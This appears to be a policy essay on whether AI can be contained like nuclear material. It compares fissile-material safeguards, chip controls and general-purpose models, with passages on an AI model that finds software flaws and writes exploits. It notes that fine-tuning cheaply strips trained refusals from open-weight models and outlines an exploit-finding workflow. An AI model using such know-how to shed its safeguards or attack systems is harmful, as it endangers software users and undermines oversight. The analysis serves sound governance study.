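# What AI containment would target: the problem of generality and dual use

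## Containment and what it would have to act on

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), containment means keeping a powerful technology under human control as it spreads. This sense comes from *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book on AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, which Mustafa Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI. The book defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, reprinted by the publisher in 2025, gives a longer definition, which adds that people must be able to exercise this control at any stage of development or deployment. In some circumstances, containment means preventing a technology from proliferating at all.

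Suleyman doubts that anyone can contain AI at present, though he thinks someone must. Almost every important technology has become cheaper and easier to use until it was everywhere, and inventors have had little say in what people did with it. Suleyman writes that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most people just wanted to play music. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, calls regulation essential but does not expect it to be enough, because it does not stop determined bad actors or accidents and leaves in place the financial and strategic reasons for building the technology. He uses "containment" to mean an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms.

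Engineers also use "containment" in a narrower sense, to mean confining one AI system in a sealed test environment with no route to the outside world. Suleyman calls this a "magic box" and mainly sets it aside. Sealing might suit extreme cases such as rogue malware or a pathogen, but for the rest he has in mind guardrails that work at several levels and could, in theory, stop a runaway catastrophe. A company that sealed one model perfectly would still have no effect on the model a rival trained last month or the copy of a third model that a stranger downloaded, and containment in the wide sense has to reach all of them.

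### Four features of the new technologies

Suleyman and Bhaskar name four features that make AI and synthetic biology unusually hard to contain. Asymmetry means a small actor can do disproportionate damage, for example by using a drone swarm against a conventional army. Hyper-evolution is the speed at which the technologies improve through short cycles of trial and revision. Autonomy is their growing ability to operate without human oversight. Omni-use is Suleyman's word for having so many uses that the older term "dual use" is too narrow.

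Asymmetry, hyper-evolution and autonomy affect how much harm an uncontained technology could do, and how fast, while omni-use affects whether a rule-maker can find something to restrict without restricting a great deal else. Suleyman contrasts a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, with a computer, which has many, and holds that a technology becomes harder to contain as its uses multiply. He gives little argument for this, but two reasons support it. Each extra use adds people who lose something when a government restricts the technology, and it adds innocent activity that a harmful project can resemble.

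*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) describes generality as the primary goal of many AI developers, who hope to help as many people in as many ways as possible. Bremmer and Suleyman write that the systems that drive cars can also drive tanks, and that an application built to diagnose diseases might be able to create one. They use "dual use" in its traditional sense of having both civilian and military uses. A broader sense suits AI better, since fraudsters and terrorists fit neither category. In this sense, a technology is dual-use if it has both beneficial and harmful uses, whoever the user is.

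Reviewers have criticized Suleyman's remedies more than this diagnosis. In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs find many of the proposals in *The Coming Wave* naive, and they expect historians of technology to call its central wave metaphor simplistic. Yet they consider its account of AI as an omni-use, fast-evolving technology the book's core analytical contribution. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in their review of the book, think Suleyman is "spot on" about the containment problem but object to his reliance on the nation-state, because almost anyone could eventually use American or Chinese advances.

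### How developers make and supply a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained model that performs many unrelated kinds of task, such as summarising an article and writing a computer program. Nobody writes instructions for each task. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers build a network of simple processing units and feed it enormous numbers of examples. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, which are called weights. After training, the weights are a very long list of numbers that holds whatever the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

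Pre-training, the first and largest stage, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips carry out, and call the total for a model its training compute. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Changing a finished model costs far less than building one. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Developers also use it to add safeguards against harmful help, by training the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, or staff and software that watch accounts for misuse. Another technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to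 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. The expense of building the first model with a given ability therefore protects its maker from competitors only for a while.

Companies supply models in two main ways. In a hosted service, the weights stay on machines the company controls, and customers use the model through a chat application or their own software. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The company can monitor what people ask, quickly add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model.

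A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Researchers can then study the model closely, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to an outside firm, and programmers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. The company also gives up nearly every means of control it had. Users can easily remove external filters and train away the refusals, nobody monitors what the model does on a private computer, and the company cannot recall it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but does not stop anyone who has saved a copy. A company can also lose control without choosing to publish the weights. Bremmer and Suleyman recall that the weights of Llama-1, a language model from Meta, leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in 2023.

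Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the gap at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, puts it at only several months. A restriction that works only through hosted services therefore limits access to any particular ability for only a short time, unless something also prevents the release of open models that have it.

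### Five criteria for a control target

To prevent a catastrophe, a government has to control something people would need to cause it, such as a substance, a machine, a skill or a transaction, because it can't expect a ban on the catastrophe itself to work. The control target is the thing that a rule counts, licenses, withholds or forbids to prevent a harm. A good control target meets five criteria.

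- Necessity: nobody can do the harm without it.
- Specificity: few harmless activities involve it.
- Observability: outsiders can detect it and measure it.
- Scarcity: few people can make it or copy it.
- Stability: the line keeps its meaning over time, so that what falls on the dangerous side today is still what ought to fall there in five years.

Writers on AI governance have drawn up similar lists. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives four properties that make computing hardware promising to regulate: regulators can detect it, quantify it and exclude people from it, and its supply chain is concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people on four such properties. These properties closely match observability and scarcity, and they show how easily a government could gain control of a thing.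 Necessity and specificity are still needed to test whether the thing has much to do with the harm. For example, a government could detect, count and ration airliners, which very few companies build, but that would not prevent cheque forgery.

Legal scholars have terms for the errors that result when that connection is weak. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the regulation's purpose, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that do. In terms of the five criteria, a target that lacks specificity leads to over-inclusion because it covers things that pose no serious danger, while one that lacks necessity leads to under-inclusion because people who intend the harm can work around it. Schuett also asks that a definition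 be precise, that officials be able to apply it with little effort and ordinary information, and that it remain usable as technology advances. These requirements largely overlap with observability and stability.

Cold tablets are a small-scale example of the dual-use problem. Many contain pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that is also a starting material for the illegal drug methamphetamine. Since 2006, American law has required pharmacies to keep these tablets behind the counter, limit how much each customer can buy, and log the sales.

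Pseudoephedrine does well on three of the criteria. A pharmacist can count boxes, and each tablet holds a known dose. Few factories make it, and nobody can copy a tablet the way they can copy a file. The line is also stable, because a gram will be exactly as useful to a drug laboratory in ten years as it is now.

Pseudoephedrine is not a very specific target, because nearly everyone who buys the tablets has a blocked nose. A rule that inconveniences all of them to stop a few criminals is over-inclusive. The cap on purchases partly fixes this. A drug laboratory needs far more than the few grams that someone with a cold needs, so *a large amount of pseudoephedrine* is a much more specific target than pseudoephedrine. Pseudoephedrine is also not necessary for making methamphetamine. Chemists can use other starting materials, and large producers in Mexico switched to them once pseudoephedrine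 became hard to get. A rule about cold tablets doesn't affect those producers, and to that extent it is under-inclusive.

Lawmakers can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. A lower cap on tablets stops more drug-makers but also more families with colds. Only a better target reduces both errors at once. A society's tolerance for over-inclusion also depends on how much harmless users lose. Suleyman notes that governments could ban chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Where there is no substitute, the same degree of over-inclusion harms these users much more.

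The criteria also affect one another. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector can easily see the tank, but to learn what it is for, they have to go inside and look at a good deal of legitimate business, including commercial secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. Poor specificity therefore makes observation more intrusive, and states may refuse to allow it. On stability, Daley warns that training compute may be workable to monitor for now but is not a permanent proxy for a model's capabilities, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

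AI itself, the most obvious target for control, is a poor one because it is hard to define. Schuett compared existing definitions of AI with the requirements for legal definitions and found them highly over-inclusive and vague. Definitions based on achieving goals in the world include programs that play games, but can exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians reliably, because it does not achieve its goals, even though that car is plainly the greater concern. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence depend on what human intelligence is, which people have long disputed. Schuett advises lawmakers to drop the term "AI", start with the specific risk they want to reduce, and regulate its main cause, such as a technical approach, an application or a capability.

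That advice narrows the search for a target but doesn't settle on one. Nuclear control targets fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs. For AI, people have proposed targeting the computing power that goes into a model, the abilities it shows in tests, the dangerous knowledge it contains, the purpose it serves and the person who uses it. Which of these, if any, meets the five criteria?

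## What fissile material does for nuclear control, and what AI lacks

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes an atom of the right kind, the atom splits and releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Fissile material can sustain this chain reaction.

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of one element that differ in mass. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't do so on its own. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges. According to the physicist John Holdren in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), about 5% enrichment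 is best for today's most common power reactors, while weapon designers are said to prefer 93%.

Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it.

### How inspectors count bomb material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. These checks, called safeguards, rely on a few numbers in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The best known is 20%, the minimum share of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency classes highly enriched uranium and nearly all plutonium as direct-use material, because someone could make an explosive from either without enriching it further. Holdren notes that a uranium explosive becomes theoretically possible at about 20%, though it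 would need an impractically large mass.

The agency also sets a "significant quantity" for each material, which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
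| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so a significant quantity of 5% reactor fuel weighs about 1,500 kilograms. The times assume that the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb. The agency uses them to work out how soon it must notice a loss, and so how often its inspectors must visit.

Nuclear safeguards consist mostly of accounting. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI models that treats the IAEA as a precedent, describes how the agency tracks all the nuclear material on a state's territory. Inspectors compare the operators' records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. According to the IAEA's glossary, a state could cheat by taking a significant quantity all at once, removing small amounts over months, replacing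 real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another site during an inspection. Inspectors can look for each of these methods by counting, weighing or measuring something.

The numbers are partly conventions. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against taking them for the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already too small. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued for cutting the figures for direct-use material by a factor of about eight. The parties disagree widely about where to set the threshold, but they all accept that kilograms of plutonium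 are the right thing to measure.

### The disanalogy argument

Many writers conclude that the nuclear approach will not transfer to AI. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material.
2. Fissile material is scarce, and inspectors can detect it.
3. Few harmless activities need it in weapon-usable form.
4. AI has no input with these properties.
5. Therefore, governments cannot copy nuclear nonproliferation for AI.

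Afina and Lewis (2023) give one of the clearest versions of this argument in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They write that controlling access to the special materials needed for a bomb physically prevents a country from making one, whereas AI is "essentially software-based and general-purpose". They also argued that nobody in 2023 had hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI, but their argument about materials would hold however dangerous AI became.

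Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material. Even a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from joining light atoms, needs a fission bomb to set it off. Fissile material is also observable. Inspectors can weigh it and detect its radiation, and Afina and Lewis point out that routine inspections can find the tiniest traces. It is scarce because making it takes large, specialised plants, and nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium. It is also a stable target, because a kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was in 1945, although better centrifuges have made enriched uranium cheaper to produce.

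Most civilian nuclear power can do without weapon-usable material, but it needs the machines that make that material. Some reactor fuels do use it, though. Mixed oxide, which is listed in the IAEA glossary, contains recycled plutonium, and some research and submarine reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024) therefore go too far in *AI and the A-bomb* when they see "hard lines between peaceful and military use" in nuclear technology. They argue that a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and that neither process has a peaceful purpose.

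### How much bomb work a power company does

Enrichment separates light uranium atoms from heavy ones, and engineers measure the work this takes in separative work units (SWU). Holdren calculates that producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% from natural uranium takes 202 SWU.

Suppose a state starts from 5% reactor fuel instead. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so if the waste stream contains 0.3%, each kilogram of bomb material takes (0.93 − 0.003) ÷ (0.05 − 0.003), or 19.7, kilograms of fuel. Making that fuel took 7.29 SWU per kilogram, or 143.6 SWU for all 19.7 kilograms. Going from 5% to 93% takes only another 58 SWU, so the state did 71% of the work just by making ordinary reactor fuel.

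Enriching uranium from 5% to 93% uranium-235 takes relatively little work because most of the work of enrichment is removing uranium-238, and most of that is removed early. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. A plant that lost none of the 7 would reach 5% by removing 860 uranium-238 atoms, and 93% by removing only about 132 more. This count somewhat exaggerates the effect, because real plants lose some uranium-235 and the work per atom varies.

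Iran, for example, had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before American strikes on its enrichment plants in June 2025, according to a leaked IAEA report. Holdren estimated that 97% of the work of enriching it to 93% was already done. The rest would have taken about 1,500 separative work units (SWU). Iran's plants could perform at least 60,000 SWU a year, so in theory they could have finished in little more than a week. That would have been enough for roughly 11 to 14 bombs. A weapon-maker could also have used the 60% material as it was and accepted a heavier or weaker bomb.

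Civilian nuclear power therefore also has a dual-use problem, with no natural gap between peaceful and military enrichment. About 2,900 modern centrifuges can supply one large reactor, and Holdren estimates that the same machines could enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year.

Nuclear inspectors can take a sample of uranium, measure its enrichment at, say, 5% or 60%, and estimate how many weeks of work remain before a bomb. AI has no comparable measurement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that one model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help with protein design on the same day "with no inspectable change in inventory". (A note in the article credits this passage largely to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.) The model's weights do not change between these requests.

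### The attempt to separate safe from dangerous work

Governments faced this problem before there was a civilian nuclear industry to protect. In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, whose members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) were hopeful because only uranium could start a chain reaction, which gave the problem "definable boundaries". Protection against misuse would be vastly more difficult, they wrote, if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

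The consultants nevertheless rejected the obvious plan of banning bombs and sending in inspectors. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy required largely the same steps, so a ban would depend on each government's good faith. Inspectors would have to know as much as the operators they watched, and a single enrichment plant of the type then in use might need 300 inspectors. The consultants concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security as long as nations ran their own plants.

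*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed dividing atomic energy work into dangerous and safe activities. An international authority would hold a monopoly on the dangerous ones, and nations and companies could pursue the safe ones. The report defined an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of three problems: getting the raw material, producing fissile material of suitable quality and quantity, or turning that material into a weapon. It classed uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives as dangerous, and radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors as safe. Power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel also counted as safe, with a minimum of supervision.

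Denaturing means mixing in another isotope that spoils the material for bombs but not for reactors, and that no ordinary chemical process can remove. The idea attracted so much public attention that the US State Department issued a clarification in April 1946, signed by Oppenheimer and eleven other scientists from the wartime bomb project. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a plant that could remove the denaturant and to process enough material for a significant number of bombs. They warned against counting on even a year unless others could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed. They concluded that denaturing would help but could not by itself make a system of control safe.

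The refusals that developers train into AI models resemble a denaturant, but fine-tuning removes them cheaply, whereas removing a denaturant required an industrial plant.

The 1946 consultants also admitted two weaknesses in their line between safe and dangerous. Safe reactors depended on dangerous ones to make their fuel, and the consultants expected each kilowatt of safe power to require about one kilowatt from the authority's own dangerous plants. Even with uranium as the target, experts would also have to keep reviewing the line. The consultants wrote that "it will not stay fixed" and that no agency deserved confidence unless qualified to keep re-examining it.

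### Bombs despite the regime

The plan had little chance amid the tensions of the early Cold War. Governments eventually adopted a system of national plants under international inspection, much of which the consultants had warned against. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty allows members to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

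Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, reviews the results of nuclear control in the magazine Asterisk (2023). In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Sixty years later, nine had the bomb. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built it since India's test in 1974, and South Africa later dismantled its six weapons. Nuclear control has also had serious failures. Under a basic safeguards agreement, inspectors visit the sites that a state declares, and Iraq ran a covert weapons programme that was discovered only around the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea secretly extracted plutonium, left the treaty in 2003 and built weapons. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on what the nuclear regime can teach us about AI, notes that the IAEA's discoveries in Iraq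 and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

Control of fissile material is only part of the reason nuclear control has succeeded. Robichaud argues that even countries of modest means could build a bomb if determined enough, and that most states decided against it after weighing the drawbacks and benefits. Alliances protected states without a bomb, states that tried to build one risked sanctions and air strikes, and a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons took hold. Export controls and safeguards made building a bomb slower, more expensive and more likely to be detected.

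If nuclear control owes much of its success to politics, the lack of an AI equivalent of plutonium matters less than Afina and Lewis suggest. But the political tools also depended on fissile material. Other states have to identify a cheat before they can punish it, and 8 kilograms of missing plutonium is evidence they can put before a council. The tools also work on governments because governments have allies and trade to lose. A fraudster or terrorist with a downloaded model has neither, and can't be offered a security guarantee.

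### Chips as the nearest equivalent

Advanced chips are the AI input most like fissile material. Data and algorithms can be copied, and skilled people can change employers, but chips are physical and expensive, and very few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

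Chips may be scarcer than the nuclear goods, but they are harder to observe. The large data centres that train leading models are hard to hide, while single chips are easy to move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of what regulators could verify through hardware, notes that chips give off no radiation that border detectors could find. American export controls have leaked as a result. Dodge and Hochberg cite Singapore's fraud charges in February 2025 against three men accused of misrepresenting the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted chips. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services, which requires no smuggling.

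Specificity is a much bigger problem, because the same chips train and run models for every purpose. In one technique that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. To protect trade secrets, the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. Robichaud also thinks computing power is AI's most likely choke point, but adds that it is hard to tell whether its owners are using it for good or ill.

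Chips are necessary mainly until training ends, since anyone who obtains the weights afterwards does not have to repeat the training. They are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are the machines that make the dangerous thing. The finished weights correspond to the enriched uranium, except that one training run is enough for any number of copies, while each bomb needs its own fissile material. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, accepts that governments could track chips much as they track weapons-grade material, but expects the ease of replicating AI to put any nonproliferation scheme under serious pressure.

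Controlling chips would still give a government some power over a model after its weights escape, because every running copy needs hardware. The government could limit a campaign that needs thousands of copies working at once, but it could do much less about a harm that takes only one good answer from one copy.

Chips are also a less stable target than uranium, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped yielding better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

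Governments can try to control the model itself, but it is harder to define what they would be controlling than it is with centrifuges. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its most recent models as export-controlled. They found the wording too vague to tell whether it covered the use of the models, the models themselves or both.

### Proposals for nuclear-style institutions

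Since 2023, the founders of OpenAI and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have called for something like an IAEA for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA one of the clearest precedents for governing advanced AI. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, argue that the world has governed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. A candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks (Euronews,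 *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), backed by independent, credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

Belfield offers one of the more detailed designs. National regulators would first require companies to report and assess their largest training runs. An International AI Agency would then set common safeguards and check that states applied them, at first through evaluations of models and later through audits of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same function as the NPT, and states without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. To enforce the import ban, governments would give each chip an identity number and log its owners, and auditors would make random checks.

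The poor specificity of chips is of some help to the scheme. Chips are useful for almost everything, so nearly every state wants them, and access is a strong reward for accepting inspection. The NPT used access to civilian nuclear technology in the same way. This part of the scheme can work without anyone telling a dangerous chip from a harmless one, as long as the suppliers stay few and act together.

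Supporters can also point out that the nuclear regime started weak. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, which serves more as a signal than a barrier. Exporters tightened their rules after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the IAEA sought wider inspection powers after the discoveries in Iraq. An AI agency with few powers might grow in the same way. The difficulty is that the nuclear regime took about three decades to toughen. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that critics commonly raise the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the speed at which AI outpaces institutions.

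Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre draw a more discouraging lesson from older treaties in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Between 1868 and 1936, European powers agreed to limits on exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aerial bombing, but none of these agreements tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Lamberth and Scharre think AI is more like those general technologies than like any weapon, so attempts to contain it are unlikely to succeed, though states might still ban particular military uses. Klyman and Piliero also prefer rules about conduct. One of their models is the agreement that American and Soviet warships would keep a safe distance from each other, which restricted what navies did but not what they owned. Such rules are better suited to states that know and watch one another than to private users, who have not signed any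 agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any treaty because they expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the terms. They want the United States and its allies to deny rivals chips and chipmaking tools instead. They and Belfield choose nearly the same control target but disagree about who should control it and for whose benefit. Their evidence of smuggling and cloud access counts against their own remedy as much as against a treaty. They cite estimates that the hardware advantage has a half-life of five to ten years, and think only strict enforcement would achieve a half-life of ten.

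In July 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to cover everything happening in Russia, China and the United States. He favoured practical work with the leading companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation.

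An AI inspectorate would also need to know what to look for. Robichaud notes that the IAEA can do its job because experts agree on which nuclear activities bring a state closer to a bomb and how to monitor them. In 2023 he saw no such consensus about which AI activities are unsafe, or even about whether anyone should monitor them. Inspectors with access to every data centre and a complete register of chips would still have to decide which models were dangerous.

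## Why useful and harmful abilities are hard to separate in a general model

An inspector deciding whether a model is dangerous would want to find a dangerous component or skill that a developer could remove while leaving the rest in use. People who doubt that such a part exists usually say that AI is dual-use. They can mean at least four different things by this, and a remedy for one may not address another.

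### Four meanings of dual use

Some dual-use technologies are physical objects, such as a fermenter that can make beer or biological agents. Personal data is a harder case. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that the records companies gather to target advertisements can also help armed forces choose whom to attack. Armed forces can use these records unaltered, and because data can be copied, companies can keep using them at the same time, which isn't possible with a single fermenter.

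A single ability can also be both useful and harmful. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported testing whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists use this kind of virus to deliver genes, so they want to know which changes it will tolerate. Anthropic warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The model predicts equally well for anyone who uses it, so a developer who weakened the ability to prevent misuse would also weaken it for gene therapists.

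An answer meant purely for defence can also help an attacker. Software companies fix flaws by publishing patches, which are small changes to the code that also reveal where the flaw was. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) notes that a large share of real-world harm comes from flaws that already have a patch, because many systems have not installed it yet. If a model writes a good patch, the same code protects the people who install it and helps attackers target those who have not, so a filter cannot remove the harmful part and keep the useful part.

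Generality is separate from dual use and means that one model has thousands of abilities built on shared skills. A model can be dual-use without being general. Scientists build protein language models only for work on proteins, but those models can also attempt the virus-shell task. With a general model, anyone who has the weights has all the abilities, so a rule that keeps the weights from a fraudster also keeps them from a bookkeeper and a medical student. A developer may also strengthen a harmful ability while working on something else, which is how Anthropic explains the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

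### How a model gains an ability that nobody aimed at

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Carlini and his colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, found that it could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner did not mean to allow. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

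According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody explicitly trained the model to hack. They describe this ability as a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

A model uses many of the same weights for different tasks. When a developer trains a model to correct faulty programs, training strengthens the connections that lead to success, and many of those connections support skills that nearly all programming needs, such as following a value through thousands of lines of code or trying a different approach after a failure. Much of hacking consists of applying these ordinary skills to somebody else's program. A model that can follow a value through a payroll program to learn why the program pays someone twice can also follow data from a stranger through a web server to find where the server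 mishandles it.

This also helps explain why an ability can seem to arrive suddenly. Suppose a task takes *n* consecutive steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and the model can't retry any of them, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. If general training raises *p* from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate rises from 64% to 90% on a two-step task, which looks like steady progress, but from about 1% to 36% on a 20-step task, which looks like a new ability. Real models do retry, so these figures only illustrate the pattern.

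Anthropic's internal tests show a jump of this kind. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each run produces, from 1 for a basic crash to 5 for complete control of the program. In roughly 7,000 runs, the previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused well over a hundred mild crashes but only one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest grades and took complete control of ten programs.

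The UK's AI Security Institute found independently that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, so there is little doubt about the ability itself. The account of where it came from is Anthropic's own, and Carlini and colleagues offer no experiment to test it, such as training a second version of the model without any material on security. A model that was not explicitly trained to hack may still have learned from text about hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists public web pages among the model's training data, and a great many of those discuss hacking.

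In 2024, Khlaaf and her co-authors raised a more basic objection. They considered it unproven that more computing power brings unforeseen abilities, and they argued that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the range of their training data. Mythos Preview's results are consistent with the claim about training data, since code and security are probably well within that range, but they make the claim less reassuring. One flaw the model found, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, so the model cannot simply have repeated a solution from its training data.

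The virus-shell test is a second example, from a different field. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train its models for this task either, yet the Mythos models outperformed sophisticated protein language models. Unintended abilities can therefore also appear outside hacking, for which a model's practice in coding might seem unusually direct preparation.

### Where repair and attack part ways

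A defender who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it must both find it first. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search for flaws by first ranking a project's files by how likely each was to contain an interesting one. Copies of the model then read the highest-ranked files, guessed at possible flaws, ran the program to check their guesses and wrote reports. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The search prompt amounted to one sentence asking the model to find a security flaw, which either a defender or an attacker might have written.

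| Step | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Read the program and learn what it should do | Yes | Yes |
| Pick out the parts most likely to contain a flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Guess at a flaw and run the program to check | Yes | Yes |
| Judge how serious the flaw is | Yes | Yes |
| Build a working exploit | Sometimes | Usually |
| Write, test and publish a patch | Yes | No |
| Enter someone else's system without permission | No | Yes |
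| Steal, spy or destroy | No | Yes |

Even the ability to build exploits is useful to defenders. Maintainers receive more reports than they can handle at once, and a working exploit can help them tell which flaws are urgent. Carlini and colleagues describe a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that they might have dismissed after reading the code, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. Mythos Preview built a working exploit, which showed that the protection did not apply there.

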